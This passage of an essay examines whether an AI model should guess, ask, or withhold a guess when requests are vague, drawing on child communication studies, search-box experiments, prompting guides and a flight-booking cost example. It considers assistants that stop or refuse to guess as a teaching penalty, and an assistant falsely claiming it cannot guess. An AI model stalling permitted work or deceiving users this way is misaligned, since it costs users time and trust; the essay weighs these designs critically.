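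Explanations can also help children who are only watching. Carmiol and Vinden (2013), in *Enhancing Preschoolers’ Understanding of Ambiguity in Communication*, had 54 preschoolers watch one doll tell another what was in a box. When the message was too vague, the listening doll said it didn't know what was in the box. For some children, it also explained that the speaker hadn't said which object it was. Children who heard the explanation got better at judging whether a message was good enough. The improvement among those who heard only "I don't know" was borderline significant. Neither group did better on a related task with partly hidden pictures.

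Other results complicate the case for stopping. In a 2012 experiment by Nilsen and Mangal, which Carmiol and colleagues also review, an adult responded to children's vague requests by handing over the wrong sticker, saying "I don't know which one you mean", or saying "Huh?" The children corrected their requests best after getting the wrong sticker. The adult never said what was missing, so this doesn't show that a wrong guess teaches more than a specific question. The children could also see at once that the sticker was wrong, and an assistant's wrong guess teaches that well only if the mistake is equally obvious.

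Carmiol and colleagues then tested whether the benefit lasts. Three-year-olds told the story of a wordless animation, then told it again to someone new one to three days later. During the first telling, one group heard general requests for clarification, another heard examples of clear descriptions, and a third got no training. The examples improved the second telling, but the requests for clarification didn't. Children may need to hear a good description as well as learn that theirs has failed. For an assistant, this would mean showing the user a complete request instead of just refusing an incomplete one.

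The sticker game suits a penalty default unusually well. The child knows exactly which sticker they want and can usually identify it in a word or two, so two of the three conditions hold from the start. But the child may not know that the listener needs that extra word. Adults generally know that a message can be too vague, and they leave details out to save effort or because they haven't thought of them. They do sometimes make similar mistakes, though. *Why Is Theory of Mind Important for Referential Communication?* (Sidera, Perpiñà and colleagues, 2016) cites research in which adults often ignored what the other person knew when interpreting a message. I think the studies of children are good evidence about what an assistant should say when it declines to guess, but weak evidence that declining would change an adult's habits.

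### Nudging adults to write longer searches

Search engine researchers have tried for decades to get adults to type more, usually without withholding anything. Agapie, Golovchinsky and Qvarfordt (2012), in *Encouraging Behavior*, surrounded the search box with a pink glow that shrank and turned blue as the query got longer. They recruited people online to solve puzzles such as finding which tree a mammal with fingerprints relies on for food. Some participants saw the glow, and some were told the system worked better with longer queries.

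| | Not told that longer queries work better | Told that longer queries work better |
|---|---|---|
| No glow | 4.2 words | 5.3 words |
| Glow | 6.6 words | 4.5 words |

The glow and the advice each seemed to work alone, but together they had almost no effect, and Agapie and colleagues couldn't explain why. Each group had only 14 to 16 people. The analysis also treated all 451 queries as independent, although they came from 61 people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Another 39 people started the task but didn't finish. If people who dislike typing dropped out of some groups more than others, that alone could have changed the averages.

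The effect did not appear in ordinary use. In *Exploring the Query Halo Effect in Site Search*, Hiemstra, Hauff and Azzopardi (2017) added the same glow to a Dutch university's search engine and randomly chose which of about 3,500 users saw it. Queries averaged 2.16 words with the glow and 2.18 without. A second version, in which the colour changed with every letter, also made no significant difference. Two of the most common queries were "library" and "matlab", and someone who types "library" may have nothing to add.

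Longer queries didn't lead to better results on that search engine either. Hiemstra and colleagues cite a theory that people will write longer queries only if this brings better results or takes less effort, and the glow changed neither. Its failure also fits the cost rule, since a blue border doesn't change what the user loses by leaving a detail out. A penalty default does change that, so the glow's failure is not strong evidence against penalty defaults. Advice may also help if people believe it. In a laboratory study that Hiemstra and colleagues review, people added about two words when a note said that writing more was likely to improve their results.

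### When models became more literal

In 2025, some AI companies gave their customers something close to a penalty default, although they didn't call it that. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* says that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally than its predecessors, which tended to infer more of what the user intended. OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* warns that the model can take unclear instructions literally, with unexpected results, and tells developers to make every instruction explicit. It gives "Do not include irrelevant information" as an example of an unclear instruction. Anthropic gave its Claude 4 customers a similar warning that year.

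If more literal models teach people to specify, prompts should have become more complete after these releases. The only evidence that they did is anecdotal. A writer for PromptHub, a company that sells tools for managing prompts, reported that GPT-4.1 infers less, so "you need to be really specific", which puts more responsibility on the developer. This is how a penalty default is meant to work, but the report is one person's impression, and a professional may not be typical of users.

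Better data might not settle the question either, because the new models also followed instructions better, and under the cost rule that is itself a reason to write more. If prompts did get longer, it would be hard to tell which change caused it. The guides could also have had an effect, since developers who read them knew in advance that missing details would matter more, while someone chatting with the same model probably had no such warning.

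OpenAI's advice has since changed. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says developers can often write shorter prompts than before, and that old prompts tend to describe the process in too much detail because earlier models needed the help. Keeping all of those instructions can make the answers mechanical. In its notes on the same model, OpenAI suggests starting with the smallest prompt that still does what the product requires. But developers should still describe what a good result looks like and which constraints matter. A traveller following this advice would leave out how to search for flights but still mention a price limit.

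OpenAI has a prompt meant to make GPT-6.2 Astra carry on when a request is unclear, and so treats a pause for the user's approval as something customers may want to remove. I don't know of a company that has advertised an assistant's refusal to guess as a way to teach users to write better requests.

### One hundred requests

This example puts numbers on the three conditions. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant to book a flight, and ten of them need a refundable ticket. Saying so takes half a minute, and getting the wrong ticket wastes an hour. The assistant always follows instructions about refunds, and it books an ordinary ticket when it has to guess. The table shows the total minutes lost if all ten know that refunds matter and if only four do.

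| What happens | All ten know | Only four know |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant guesses, and nobody mentions refunds | 600 | 600 |
| The assistant guesses, and those who know mention refunds | 5 | 362 |
| The assistant asks everyone about refunds | 50 | 50 |
| The assistant stops and names refunds | 50 | 50 |
| The assistant stops without saying why | 50 | 410 |

I assume that everyone takes half a minute to respond to a question or a stop. When the assistant stops without saying what is missing, users who know about refunds mention them, and the others tell it to go ahead. The half-minute assumption favors the unexplained stop, because users may take much longer to work out what is missing. If they each take two minutes, the totals rise to 200 and 560.

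If only four people know that refunds matter, and those four say so, stopping without explanation loses more time than guessing. The other six get the wrong ticket either way, and the stop also takes half a minute from everyone else. An assistant that names the missing detail avoids this by telling the six that refunds matter.

Asking everyone takes 50 minutes, less than the hour lost to a single wrong ticket. Asking is therefore worthwhile whenever more than one in 120 silent users would otherwise get the wrong ticket. But this calculation covers only one detail, with an hour at stake. Asking about 20 details would take 1,000 minutes, more than the 600 lost by guessing about refunds, and most of those details would matter much less.

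In this example, stopping and naming the missing detail takes as long as asking about it. It doesn't save time later either, because a user who has learned to mention refunds in advance spends half a minute doing that instead of half a minute answering a question. Learning to specify in advance helps more when a question would arrive at a bad time. For example, if an agent reaches the missing detail after its user has gone to bed, the work might have to wait until morning.

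An assistant can also ask once and store the answer as a standing instruction. If each of the 100 people books 20 flights with the same needs, this takes 50 minutes in total instead of 1,000. Users would spend the same 50 minutes if a penalty got them to write the instruction themselves.

A penalty default could still help people in the first row, who know that refunds matter but have stopped mentioning them because the assistant usually guesses well. Getting them to speak up again would cut the loss from 600 minutes to 5 if all ten know, and to 362 if only four do. The assistant could do this without making its result worse, by saying in advance that it books non-refundable tickets unless told otherwise. An ordinary ticket is already a penalty for these ten people, and they are silent because they don't expect it. Similarly, the rule in *Hadley v. Baxendale* gives shippers a reason to speak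 only if they know that the carrier's liability is capped.

People penalized for not mentioning refunds might also become more careful about other details, including ones the assistant would never notice were missing. The evidence is mixed. In the 2007 sticker study, the four-year-olds applied what they had learned to a new task, but the children who watched the dolls didn't. After a mistake, adults describing tangrams wrote more about that figure but not about the next one. If people learn one detail at a time, penalizing them for omitting refunds won't get them to name the airport.

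### Objections to withholding a guess

A penalty default assumes that the user has an answer to give, but many users don't have one yet. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper about what they call "Fantasia interactions", that people often come to an assistant with only a vague goal and work out what they want along the way. Someone who asks for an essay may not have decided what it should argue. If the assistant writes the whole essay, that first version can limit what the user considers afterwards.

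This is an argument against guessing, but it doesn't support a penalty either. If the assistant refused to write until the user supplied a thesis, the user might invent one just to get past the refusal. Jo and colleagues similarly object that much of the work on clarifying questions treats users as if they already knew what they wanted and had merely failed to say so. They would have the assistant work out how far the user has got. Early on, it might offer several angles for the essay, and it would write a draft only once the user had settled on an outline. Their paper proposes this as a direction for research, so we don't yet know whether users would like it.

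Even users who know what they want may find the questions tiresome. Jo and colleagues describe the choice between answering and asking as minimizing

*M* + λ*C*,

where *M* is the expected harm from a wrong response, *C* is the cost of getting more information from the user, and λ is how heavily the developer weighs that cost. In the flight example, guessing gives an *M* of 600 when nobody speaks up, and asking gives a *C* of 50. Asking is better unless λ is above 12, meaning that the developer counts a minute spent answering questions as worse than 12 minutes lost to a wrong ticket. For a detail where a mistake loses only five minutes, *M* falls to 50, and asking is no longer worthwhile once λ exceeds 1. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that reducing mistakes this way can become paternalistic, and that people differ in how much friction they will accept.

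The burden also falls unevenly. Someone writing in a second language may need longer to state the same detail, and a novice is less likely to know that it matters. Suppose 20 of the 100 travellers need two minutes to explain their ticket requirements instead of half a minute. The whole group then spends 80 minutes answering, and those 20 people account for half of that. A literal assistant could make the task even harder for them, because it would follow the exact words of a sentence they may have phrased badly. Asking them to choose between "refundable" and "non-refundable" would remove much of the difference, while stopping without an explanation would increase it.

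An assistant that claims it can't make a good guess when it can is deceiving its user, even if the user ends up writing better requests. Saying "I can choose a fare for you, but you may lose the money if you cancel" gives the user the same reason to be specific without deceiving them. The assistant should also let the user tell it to guess anyway. This weakens the penalty for being vague, but some users will have good reasons to accept the risk, and they know their plans better than the assistant does.

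Even if the penalty is honest, a company whose assistant declines to guess could lose customers to a rival whose assistant guesses. In the flight example, asking saves the 100 travellers 550 minutes in total, but 90 of them would do better with the rival, because they would get the same ticket without spending half a minute on a question. Only the other ten benefit from being asked, and some of them may never find out what it saved them. The strict web format XHTML had the same difficulty, since visitors could switch to a browser that displayed faulty pages. People do seem ready to switch when something doesn't suit them. In a study described below, six of the 12 regular users of Chinese social media apps who were interviewed said they move to a different app when their feed gets repetitive.

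### Letting users edit a proposal

An assistant can also get users to specify more by making it easier. It can write out what it thinks they want and let them correct it. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tested a version of this for people who are bored with their social media feed but can't say what they would prefer. Both are affiliated with Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company.

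Xie and Qi describe their design as making the user an editor instead of an author. The assistant waits until the user has scrolled past about 20 posts, then describes the feed. It might say that three-quarters of the feed is food and fashion and that the user tends to pause on posts about travel. The user can click one of a few options, such as more travel or less food, or type a reply. The assistant asks at most one further question and gradually mixes in new posts.

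The study randomly assigned 28 people to this assistant or to one that used the same language model but waited for the user to speak first. People typed an average of 6.1 characters when the assistant made suggestions and 73.2 when it waited. They also rated the version that made suggestions as much less effort (2.74 versus 4.52 on a seven-point scale). Their sense of control didn't differ significantly between the two.

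Seven people, half of those whose assistant waited, didn't open the chat in the first five minutes. Four of them said later that they hadn't known what to say, and the other three hadn't noticed the chat icon. An assistant that stopped without naming the missing detail would leave its users similarly unsure what to say.

People in this study typed less without specifying less, because a click on "less food" states a preference as clearly as a sentence would. But they could click only on the options the assistant offered. Some wanted to go further once they had a direction, and four of the nine people who went on to a third exchange switched to typing.

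The result may not carry over to bookings or programming, because a bad suggestion in a feed only means scrolling past a few dull posts. The study measured how many kinds of content people explored and how they felt about it, not whether the suggestions were right, since there is no right answer to compare with when someone doesn't know what they want. Each person had one session of about 25 minutes, so the study can't show whether suggestions leave people better or worse at describing what they want on their own. The assistant that made suggestions also differed from the other in several ways, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the clickable options from that of describing the feed.

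For the flight, the assistant could show a summary before it books, such as "Boston on Friday at nine, window seat, non-refundable". If each of the 100 travellers takes six seconds to read this and the ten who need a refund all correct it, the total is 15 minutes, compared with 50 for asking everyone. But if one of the ten overlooks "non-refundable", the total rises to 74.5 minutes, which is worse than asking everyone. This is a real risk, since the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent less time checking when they believed the AI was more accurate. The danger Jo and colleagues see in first drafts also applies here, because a traveller who would have chosen an aisle seat may leave "window" as it is.

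The assistant can reduce this risk by filling in only details where a mistake would do little harm or be easy to see. For our traveller, it could propose the seat and departure time but leave the refund question blank and wait for an answer before booking.
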